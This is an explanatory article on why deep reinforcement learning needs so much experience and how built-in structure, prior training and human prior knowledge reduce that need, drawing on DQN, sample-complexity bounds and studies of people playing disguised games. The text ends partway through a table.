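# Sample inefficiency in deep reinforcement learning and the case for built-in structure

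## What sample efficiency and built-in structure mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. Without being shown the right move, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and since the mid-2010s it has produced programs that beat people at video games, Go and poker. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the early programs used several orders of magnitude more data than human experts do on Atari games and chess.

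One proposed remedy is to build structure into the agent before learning starts, such as reflexes, rhythm-generating circuits, wiring copied from an animal, a memory system, or assumptions about objects. Other researchers have instead pursued general-purpose agents, which now reach roughly human scores on Atari from two hours of play, and models pretrained on large stores of data. Comparing these approaches requires care about what counts as experience and what counts as built in.

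### States, actions and rewards

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent chooses an action based on the environment's current state, then receives a reward and a new state. The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In an Atari game, the agent sees the screen, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is usually the change in score.

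A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into an action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the return from time t is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, while the same reward ten steps later adds only about 0.35. A reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 10. Many algorithms estimate values instead of searching for a policy directly. A value is the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state.

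In a small problem, the agent can keep its policy or its values in a table with one row per state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, so the agent needs a function with adjustable parameters instead. "Deep" means that this function is a neural network with at least one layer of units between input and output. The network usually starts with random connection weights, which gradient descent adjusts a little at a time. Unlike a change to a table entry, an adjustment for one position also changes the network's output for similar positions.

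### Counting experience

Sample efficiency describes how little interaction with the environment a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score on a chosen task. The alternative is to fix the number of samples and compare scores, but the results are harder to interpret because, as Dorner points out, it is unclear whether twice the score in a game means playing twice as well. The same difficulty affects the ratio in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), which divides an agent's score by the number of frames it trained on. Atari 100k, the best-known test of sample efficiency, nevertheless compares scores after a fixed amount of training, 100,000 steps on each of 26 games.

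A step is one action and its result, whereas a frame is one screen image. Atari games run at 60 frames per second and most agents act once every four frames, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames, or an hour and 51 minutes of play. The older standard budget was 500 times as large, at 50 million steps, which *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) converts to about 39 days.

The term "environment steps" does not have a fixed meaning. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* uses it for the 100,000 decisions. *CURL* (2020), which presents a method for learning from images, calls those "interaction steps" and uses "environment steps" for the 400,000 frames. A reader who assumes the term means the same thing in both papers will be off by a factor of four. Dorner's conversion of 200 million frames into playing time also contains a unit error, giving hours instead of days.

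Counting episodes, complete runs from start to finish, causes a worse problem because agents can get very different amounts of practice from the same number of episodes. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that lets programs play Atari games, trained each agent for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes. An agent that lost every game after thirty seconds would have practiced for about 42 hours, and one that always survived to the limit for more than 17 days. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) objects to counting episodes because good players last longer in many games, so an agent that improves early receives more data and pulls further ahead. It recommends counting frames, including those the agent skips, because how often an agent acts is itself a design choice.

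Sample efficiency does not measure training time. In Dorner's figures, the deep Q-network, a 2015 Atari agent, took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, while the later agent MuZero took 12 hours to process 20 billion. MuZero processed frames 1,900 times as fast but used 100 times as many.

Sample counts leave out some experience. An agent with a world model, an internal model of how the environment responds to actions, can practise on imagined games, but Atari 100k counts only real ones. A robot's count may likewise include only a few thousand steps on the laboratory floor and not the millions it took in a simulator. An agent can also learn from the same recorded steps many times, which uses more computation but no more samples. The deep Q-network updated its weights once every four steps, while the agents that Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) compared in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement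 Learning at Scale* made two updates per step, eight times as many.

Experience gained before the count starts is a bigger problem. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that first learn from existing recordings of play and then receive the standard 100,000 steps, and only those steps are counted. Leaving out the recordings is legitimate if they already exist and took no extra effort to collect, but the result cannot be compared with that of an agent that began with random weights. People have the same advantage on a much larger scale. The human testers whose scores serve as the Atari reference had about two hours to learn each game, but they already had years of experience seeing and handling objects, and brains shaped by evolution.

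### The human-normalised score

Raw scores in different games are on different scales, so researchers convert them:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1. In the game Alien, Feigenbaum and colleagues list 184.8 points for random play, 7128.0 for the human, and 1092.4 for one of their agents after 100,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The agent's normalized score is (1092.4 − 184.8) / (7128.0 − 184.8) = 907.6 / 6943.2, or about 0.13.

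The same agent scores 82.7 in Boxing, where random play scores 0.3 and the human 12.0, so its normalised score is about 7. Its mean over the two games is 3.6, which looks far above human level even though the agent plays one of them very badly. Reports therefore often give the median as well, though *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) warns that a few games can determine it. Feigenbaum and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

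The comparison also depends on which human is the reference. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) allows the formula to use either an average player or the best on record, and an agent can be superhuman compared with the first but weak compared with the second. Papers describe the reference differently even for the same 26 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues refer to average human performance, while the 2020 paper on self-predictive representations refers to experts.

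### Inductive bias and the bias-variance trade-off

Any finite set of observations is compatible with many different rules, so a learner needs some basis besides the data for choosing among them. An inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some rules over others. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that, from a Bayesian point of view, this bias is a prior over the functions the learner might end up with. Botvinick and colleagues name weak inductive bias as one of two main reasons why early deep reinforcement learning was slow, because a generic network can represent almost any rule and so needs a great deal of data to settle on one.

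The classical statement of the problem is by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Suppose that many copies of a learner each receive a different training set D of the same size. For an input x, let f(x; D) be a copy's prediction and E[y | x] the best possible one. The average squared error then splits in two:

$$E_D\big[(f(x;D) - E[y|x])^2\big] = \big(E_D[f(x;D)] - E[y|x]\big)^2 + E_D\big[(f(x;D) - E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]$$

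The first term is the squared bias, which is large when the copies are wrong on average. The second is the variance, which is large when their answers depend heavily on which examples happened to be in the sample. For example, a learner might predict by averaging the k most similar examples it has seen. With k = 1, it fits the noise in the data (low bias, high variance). With k equal to the size of the training set, it gives the same answer to every question (high bias, low variance). An inductive bias is an assumption, and it produces the error called "bias" in the formula only where the assumption is wrong.

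More data reduces variance, and so does restricting the set of functions a learner can choose from. Geman and colleagues wrote that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train". They concluded that for problems such as recognising objects in real scenes, learning everything from examples would take too many examples, and designers would have to hard-wire the important properties. They tested this approach on small images of handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour learner that compared images pixel by pixel did about as well as a neural network. Its errors fell markedly when it instead measured similarity by how much one shape must deform to match another, so that a digit shifted sideways counted as unchanged. A built-in assumption like this helps only if the restricted set of functions still contains the right answer or something close to it.

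Convolutional networks, the standard networks for images, are the most familiar success of this kind. In a generic multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels and a layer with one unit per pixel, that takes 100 million weights. If each unit connects only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the number drops to 250,000. If all units also share the same weights, the network has only 25 to learn for each feature detector, and once it learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere in the image. This is an architectural bias, which is built into the wiring rather than the training data or the reward. The deep Q-network also used convolutional layers, so even an agent that learned Atari "from scratch" started with an assumption about images.

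Later results have complicated the 1992 argument. On the classical account, test error should fall and then rise again as a model grows more flexible. Very large networks often show a second fall, known as double descent, after the point where they can fit their training data exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains this through inductive bias: a learner can keep a huge range of possible solutions and still prefer the simple ones. In one demonstration, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term matched or beat both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size. Wilson also cites work in which a soft preference for a symmetry often matched a hard constraint when the symmetry was exact, and clearly beat it when the symmetry was only approximate.

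So some preference is unavoidable, but it need not be a restriction. Nor does a designer have to supply it.

### Where the structure can go

| Place | What is there beforehand | What is left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Which units connect and which share weights | The strengths of the connections |
| Initial weights | Strengths that already give useful behaviour | Corrections to that behaviour |
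| A fixed controller under the learner | A reflex or gait that works by itself | When to adjust or override it |
| A memory system | A store of past events and a rule for recalling them | Which situations are alike |
| A world model | Assumptions, for instance that the world consists of objects | How these particular objects behave |
| Earlier training | Knowledge from other tasks or data | Whatever is new in this task |

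A fixed controller can be a pre-wired control loop, such as a reflex that turns a robot away from a wall. It can also be a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm, such as a gait, without rhythmic input. The table omits the reward because the reward defines the agent's goal, and adding hints about how to reach that goal can lead the agent to miss it. For example, a chess program that earns points for captures may capture pieces and lose the game.

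Built-in structure can depend on learning. In the episodic memory systems that Botvinick and colleagues describe, the agent stores each state with the discounted rewards that followed. It then values a new state by averaging the stored results, giving more weight to more similar states, so a single good outcome can influence the next decision. These systems have a built-in assumption that similar states call for similar actions, but the better-performing versions have to learn which states count as similar, through slow, ordinary learning.

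Earlier training can supply a very strong bias. Botvinick and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, for six trials before switching to a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which new object hid the food. If their first choice was wrong, they chose the other object from then on. Recurrent neural networks trained on a long series of such tasks also came to learn in one trial. Both the monkeys and the networks are extremely sample-efficient if only the trials with the last pair are counted.

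Innate structure is present before any experience, while prior structure is present before the task in question. The rule that Harlow's monkeys used was prior to each new pair of objects but not innate, since they had learned it from earlier pairs. A convolutional network's weight sharing is both innate and prior. Botvinick and colleagues treat evolution as a very slow learning process, so structure that is innate in an individual animal was acquired by its lineage through a long history of trial and error.

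"Bootstrapping" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning it means updating one estimate from another. Suppose an agent values its current state at 5, takes a step, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state it values at 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the agent moves its estimate from 5 some way towards 8.2 without waiting for the episode to end. In robotics and the study of animal behaviour, bootstrapping more often means starting learning with a ready-made behaviour, such as a reflex that keeps a robot safe long enough for it to learn something better. Bootstrapping in this second sense can help the first kind. If every estimate starts at zero and no reward ever arrives, the updates leave every estimate at zero. A reflex that happens to lead to a reward produces a nonzero estimate, which later updates can spread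 to other states.

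## The deep Q-network on Atari: why learning from reward alone is slow

The deep Q-network, or DQN, brought deep reinforcement learning to wide attention when Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in February 2015. DeepMind researchers Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that it beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half of them. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, but trained the network separately for each one, starting from random weights. It gave the agent only the screen, the available actions and the score.

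One run used the older standard budget of 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, roughly 460 times the human tester's two hours of practice. Part of the gap comes from what the tester already knew, and the rest from how the agent learns. As Kumaran and Hassabis point out, a newcomer to Breakout knows from real life how a ball bounces off a wall, while DQN started without that knowledge.

### How DQN learns

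DQN estimates action values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The network receives the last four screens and outputs one such number for each joystick action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent computes a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a; θ). This is called bootstrapping because the second term of y is itself based on an estimate, the predicted value of the best next action. DQN uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

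The agent keeps its latest million steps in a replay memory and draws 32 of them at random for each update. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so training on them in order would skew the whole network towards the current situation. The memory also lets the agent reuse experience. With one update every four steps, DQN uses each step about eight times before discarding it. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely when they switched replay off.

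In the target, θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, called the target network, which the agent refreshes every 10,000 updates. Without this copy, every update would shift the target along with the estimate, and increases in one could keep raising the other.

DQN explores by choosing some of its actions at random; otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The share of random actions starts at 100%, falls to 10% early in training, and stays there.

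### Small weight changes and weak assumptions

Botvinick and colleagues give two main reasons why DQN and its contemporaries learn slowly. The first is that they adjust their weights in small steps. All states share the same weights, so a change large enough to learn from one event in a single step would damage what the network had learned about other states, a failure known as catastrophic interference. Small steps also limit the effect of a lucky result, but they make learning take many repetitions. A rule that moves an estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to its target each time needs 22 repetitions to cover 90% of the original distance.

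The second source of sample inefficiency is weak inductive bias. DQN has convolutional layers, but its architecture doesn't build in the assumption that a patch of colour is an object, or that an object still exists when something hides it. Botvinick and colleagues describe a small experiment that shows how a correct assumption can speed up learning. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. In one version the probabilities are independent, and in the other they always add up to one, so a payout from the left lever is also evidence against the right one. Recurrent networks trained on many problems with linked probabilities found the better lever faster than networks trained on problems with independent ones.

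Botvinick and colleagues review two remedies, episodic memory and advance training on many related tasks, and both depend on slow learning beforehand. They conclude that fast learning in general depends on earlier slow learning, so a fast learner that seems to need less experience has often used that experience earlier.

Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, made a broader complaint in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018). He imagines someone who has never played any game trying to learn a board game, knowing the legal moves but neither the goal nor the scoring. After thousands of games, this person just manages to win. Kurenkov asks why anyone would want a machine to learn this way. The usual defence is that a learner without preconceptions can surpass its teachers, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did. He replies that prior knowledge can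 inform a learner without limiting what it can eventually learn. He argues by analogy, which does not show how many of AlphaGo Zero's millions of games prior knowledge would have saved.

### Finding a reward and carrying it back

Some of the slowness comes from the reward signal, so better assumptions would not remove all of it. Suppose a game consists of 20 consecutive choices between left and right. Only one option is correct each time, a wrong choice ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 point after the twentieth correct choice. An agent whose estimates all start at zero has no reason to prefer either option, so it guesses. Its chance of making all 20 choices correctly is (1/2)²⁰, so it needs 2²⁰ episodes on average, about 1.05 million, to see its first reward. Each additional choice would double that number.

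Until then the agent learns nothing, because every target is zero. The first reward raises only the value of the correct choice in state 20, because when the agent passed through each earlier state, the next state still had a value of zero.

To raise the value in state 19, the agent must get there again and choose correctly, which takes 19 lucky guesses, or about 2¹⁹ episodes. State 18 then takes about 2¹⁸, and so on, because each successful visit carries the value back by only one state. If the agent repeated the whole winning route every time, 19 more episodes would be enough, but it cannot do that until the values have spread. Spreading them back to the start takes 2¹⁹ + 2¹⁸ + … + 2, or about another 1.05 million episodes, roughly as many as it took to find the reward.

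Replay helps because the agent can learn from the winning episode again without replaying the game, but value still moves back slowly. A step stays in DQN's memory for a million further steps, during which the target network refreshes 25 times. The value can move back at most one state per refresh, and only if the agent draws the right step from memory, which has a probability of about 27% each time. So before the winning episode drops out of memory, its value would reach about seven of the 20 states, not counting any generalisation between similar states. Later Atari agents look several steps ahead in each update, which moves value back faster.

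An agent that assumes a restart means its last choice was wrong would hardly need the reward, because it can switch to the other option next time. It then makes at most 20 mistakes and finishes within 21 episodes, or in 11 on average. The agent that learns from reward alone sees the same restarts but doesn't use them. The assumption could do harm, for example in a game where the agent has to go through a restart to make progress.

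The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is much like the chain. The player must climb ladders, cross a gap and avoid a skull to reach a key, which earns the first points. The 2015 DQN scored zero. One remedy is to give the agent a bonus reward for reaching states it has rarely visited, and agents trained with such bonuses later scored well.

### The hide-and-seek figure

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are a much larger example of sample inefficiency. They supposedly needed up to 380 million episodes, but that figure, from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), measures something more specific. Teams of hiders and seekers played against each other in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. The hiders learned to build shelters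 from boxes after about 25 million episodes. The seekers learned to climb in over ramps at about 100 million, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away about 10 million later.

At the 380 million mark, the seekers discovered a fifth strategy, climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter. Training continued past that point, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. The news site Inverse reports a total of nearly 500 million games. Both numbers measure how long the two sides took to work through a series of strategies while each kept changing the problem for the other. The agents learned to play hide-and-seek crudely much earlier, near the start of training.

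The agents still needed a lot of experience. In a separate measurement of their standard model, Baker and colleagues counted 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach the ramp-locking stage. These agents also had more built in than DQN. They received the positions, velocities and sizes of objects instead of pixels, had ready-made actions for grabbing and locking, and used a network that processed each object separately. With this structure, the agents didn't have to learn to see, but they still had to discover each new use of a box or ramp by chance.

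### Unstable value estimates

Bootstrapping also introduces errors into the learner's targets. Each target uses the maximum of several noisy estimates, which is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the average target is 0.5.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a second way for estimates to inflate. Suppose action a earns a reward r in state s and leads to a similar-looking state s′. The update raises Q(s, a) and, because the network generalises between similar states, also raises Q(s′, a). Action a now looks best in s′, which raises the target for s, and the cycle repeats. If the agent kept replaying that one step, its estimate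 would approach r/(1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, even if no second reward follows.

As evidence, they trained an agent on Alien, which has 18 actions, and counted how often the next action that looked best was the one the agent had just taken. The counts were consistently high in batches of 32 steps, where about 1.8 matches would be expected if the choices were unrelated. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because repeating an action is often correct, as when a figure is walking down a corridor.

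Noise in the value estimates can also slow learning without inflating them. When two actions are nearly equal in value, a small error can change which one the agent takes, and therefore what data it collects next.

These problems limit the most obvious way to save experience, learning more from each recorded step. Chen and colleagues found that under heavy reuse a few weights grow very large while most barely change, and they link this to the network losing plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Earlier work they review found that agents overfit their first experiences and that many units became inactive. So an engineer cannot simply raise DQN's eight uses per step to 800. Later, more efficient agents reuse data far more, but they need countermeasures such as periodically resetting some weights.

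### A lower bound for problems without structure

Better algorithms can reduce all of these costs, but only down to a limit if they assume nothing about how states resemble one another. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, derived that limit, and most later work cites the 2013 journal version. They consider a problem with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The learner has a generative model, a simulator in which it can try any action in any state as often as it likes, so exploration is no obstacle. To estimate all the optimal action values to within ε with high probability, in the worst case it needs a number of samples of the order

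$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

multiplied by a logarithmic factor. They also showed that a simple method achieves this order, so no cleverer algorithm can do much better across all such problems.

For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives 400/(0.01³ × 1²) = 4 × 10⁸. The problem is tiny, and the required precision is modest because values can reach 100.

The kind of problem used in the proofs shows where the number comes from. In one such problem, every state gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays there, and each action carries a small risk of sending the agent to a dead end with no reward. If an action keeps the agent in place with probability q, its value is 1/(1 − γq). An ordinary action with q = 0.99 has a value of about 50.25, and a slightly better one with q = 0.9901 has a value of about 50.50. To tell them apart, the learner must distinguish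 a 1% risk from a 0.99% risk, which takes about a million trials (0.01 × 0.99/0.0001²). Testing one action in one state gives no information about the other 399 state-action combinations, so the learner needs about 400 million trials in all.

The formula describes how the number of samples grows, not the exact number required. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, identified gaps in the 2013 proof, including an assumption that samples from one state-action pair carry no information about another, although the pairs in the original construction share a parameter. They proved a new bound of the same order, with explicit constants, for learners that decide in advance how many samples to take of each pair. In the example above, with a 10% chance of failure allowed, such a learner needs at least 26 million samples to find a policy within 1/27 of optimal. For a policy within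 1 of optimal, the true worst case lies between about 36,000 samples, the new lower bound, and about 6 trillion, their matching upper bound.

The main result holds despite the gaps. Zurek and Chen list a 2020 bound with the same dependence on S, A, γ and ε that covers learners free to choose samples as they go. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extends the limit to agents that learn by ordinary interaction, without a simulator.

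Without assumptions about structure, every algorithm needs a lot of experience on some problems. Suppose the learner knows that the 100 states fall into five kinds, and that states of the same kind behave alike. It then has 20 combinations to examine instead of 400, and the same formula gives 2 × 10⁷. Atari games have far more possible screens than DQN could have seen in its 50 million steps, so DQN must already have relied on similarities between screens.

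### How much one episode can teach

Information theory offers another way to see the cost. If an episode ends in success with probability p and in failure otherwise, its outcome carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 1/2. In the chain of 20 choices, p is 2⁻²⁰ for a random player, and an episode carries about 0.00002 bits. The solution takes 20 bits to write down, one for each choice. At that rate, the million or so episodes that random play needs deliver about 21 bits.

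Since 2025 researchers have applied the same reasoning to large language models. Companies pretrain these models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two stages in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of text supplies about 3 bits of information. A pass-or-fail task supplies at most 1 bit, and the model may write 10,000 tokens before receiving that bit, or perhaps a million on long tasks. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining.

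Ord calls these limits ceilings because a model may learn less than the data offers. Partial credit can raise the 1-bit limit, and a bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. He also suggests that reinforcement learning would deepen narrow skills without adding the breadth that pretraining gives.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by a group led by John Schulman at the AI company Thinking Machines, tests whether reinforcement learning can work as well when it trains only a small part of a model. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. In one experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At 1 bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, so even an add-on with 3 million parameters should have ample room for everything the model could learn. Training this add-on worked as well as training all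 of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. The group calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, received only 5.3 million bits in its whole reinforcement learning run.

The information argument predicts this match, but it would also occur if the model needed little changing. *TinyLoRA*, from Meta's FAIR laboratory, trained only 13 parameters and reached 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. It used a Qwen model, however. Thinking Machines had avoided Qwen for its main mathematics comparison because Qwen's pretraining data already improves its mathematics, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning.

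Something can be hard to learn from reward even if it fits in a few kilobytes. Bridgewater (2026) describes a method for compressing what a model learned through reinforcement learning to that size. Training so few parameters directly often gave poor results because rewards were sparse, so the method first trains a large model, then trains a small add-on to learn from it with feedback on every token.

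Computation is a separate problem from sample inefficiency. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a model needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation to gain as much as it would from using 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that such estimates rest on little data and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

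If an agent learns so little from each episode, the success of reinforcement learning in language models needs explaining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses this question, which long puzzled its author, who had accepted Ord's reasoning. Part of the answer is probably that pretraining on text gives language models a much better starting point than random play. An agent that already makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of the 20 steps completes the chain about once in eight episodes, while a random player needs about a million. At 97%, the agent succeeds slightly more than half the time, and each episode provides almost the full bit of information.

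## People playing games with their prior knowledge disguised

People rarely start a new video game by pressing buttons at random, because they recognise much of what is on the screen. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps by redrawing a game so that players' prior knowledge no longer applied. For example, a key drawn as a plain coloured square still opens the door, but players can't use their knowledge of keys to find the key.

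The study began with a small game in which a robot must reach a princess. Forty people finished it without instructions in just under a minute, using about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played a version whose new textures hid what things were and where the robot could walk. They took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version, so the disguise reduced people's advantage in inputs from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

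### The disguised platform game

The main experiment used a larger game, modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which DQN scored zero. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. The only reward comes at the door, and any fatal mistake restarts the game. For each version, Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and nobody played twice. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but they did not know the goal. They had at most 30 minutes.

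Most versions changed only the appearance of the game. Some hid its affordances, which are the things a player can do with each object, such as stand on it or climb it. Three others changed how ladders, gravity or the arrow keys worked. The figures are averages per player.

| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
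| Hidden meanings | Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Reversed meanings | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, ladders like fire, and the key and door like spikes and enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Hidden objects | Plain blocks again, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Hidden affordances | Textures like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
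| Hidden similarity | Affordances hidden, and every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Unusual ladders | Climbing took the up key, then right and left in alternation | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Sideways gravity | The whole screen turned by 90 degrees | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Reversed controls | Each arrow key did the opposite | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
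| All of the visual disguises | Meanings, objects, affordances and similarity hidden together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects' meanings were hidden, only 42 of 120 players did, which suggests that players had worked out the goal by recognising the two objects. Misleading pictures slowed players more than uninformative ones did (6.1 minutes against 4.3).

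With all the visual disguises in place, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates the difficulty. These players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and struggled to finish that game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

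### Why knowing about objects matters more than knowing about ladders

In Dubey and colleagues' ranking of prior knowledge, the most important assumption is that visibly distinct things are worth exploring. The second is that things that look alike behave alike. Meanings and affordances are roughly tied for third, and knowing how to handle particular objects is last. The ranking does not include gravity and controls, but changing either slowed players by only about a minute.

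The order is less certain than it looks, because some versions add one disguise to another. The version with hidden objects also hides meanings, so it should be compared with the 4.3 minutes players took when only meanings were hidden. Hiding objects adds 3.4 minutes to that. Hiding similarity adds 2.9 minutes to the version with hidden affordances. Compared with the original game, hiding affordances adds 2.9 minutes and hiding meanings adds 2.5. Hiding objects still adds the most time, but the other three increases are close together.

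The order reverses when the effects are measured as multiples. Hiding affordances makes the game take 2.6 times as long, hiding meanings 2.4 times, hiding objects 1.8 times and hiding similarity 1.6 times. The experiment is better evidence that general assumptions still save a lot of time after specific knowledge is gone than it is for either order.

One reason is that general assumptions help people replace the specific knowledge they have lost. Someone who cannot recognise the ladders needs to climb only one, and can then look for others with the same texture. When affordances were hidden, players therefore started slowly and then sped up. When every ladder looked different, they were still slow near the top of the level because they had to discover each ladder separately.

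Assuming that objects matter also shrinks the search. Suppose a level has 100 places to stand and ten visible objects, and the player must visit two particular places in the right order. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possibilities if the player considers every place, but only 10 × 9 = 90 if the player considers just the objects. Recognising the key and the door reduces the 90 to one, but only in games that have keys and doors, whereas the assumption about objects applies to almost any game.

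Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in what looked like empty space and placed a princess in view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed the hidden rewards. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The learning agent on the same disguises

The disguises might have made the game harder for any learner, for example by cluttering the screen. To check, Dubey and colleagues gave a learning agent disguised versions of the small robot game, since the larger one was too hard for it. A standard algorithm did not come close to solving even the small game in 10 million steps, so they used an agent that earns a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly.

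Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to this agent, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the network's convolutional layers. The agent had no prior knowledge of ladders, but the structure of its network already favoured the assumption that similar-looking things behave similarly.

These results support the view that people slowed down because they had lost useful knowledge. The check is fairly weak, though, because it averages only five runs of each version, all successful, and could have missed a moderate slowdown.

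The figures also suggest that visual knowledge accounts for only part of people's advantage. Players of the small game made a little over 50 inputs per second. At that rate, people would have made about 60,000 inputs in the 20 minutes they needed with all the visual disguises, while the agent needed 4 million in an easier game. People still understood physics and the controls, and they knew that games have goals. They may also learn better from each attempt, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The agent was also less efficient than later ones.

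### How quickly people learn Atari games

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded people playing four real Atari games. The researchers chose Frostbite and Venture, in which people outperformed an improved version of DQN, and Amidar and Stargunner, in which the network did better. Each player had at least 15 minutes on a game they had never played, and knew only that the controls were the arrow keys and the space bar. Frostbite had 71 players, and the other games had 18 or 19 each.

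People did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they passed the network's 115-hour scores, and in Frostbite and Venture they also passed its 920-hour scores. In every game except Amidar, they matched DeepMind's professional tester within the 15 minutes. The curves show each player's best score so far, whereas the tester's score is an average over many games, so this last comparison favours the beginners.

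In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and avoids birds and other dangers. Tsividis and colleagues gave separate groups a blurred screen, the original instruction manual, or a video of another player lasting 1 minute 26 seconds. They then compared scores in the first game:

| Condition | Players | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
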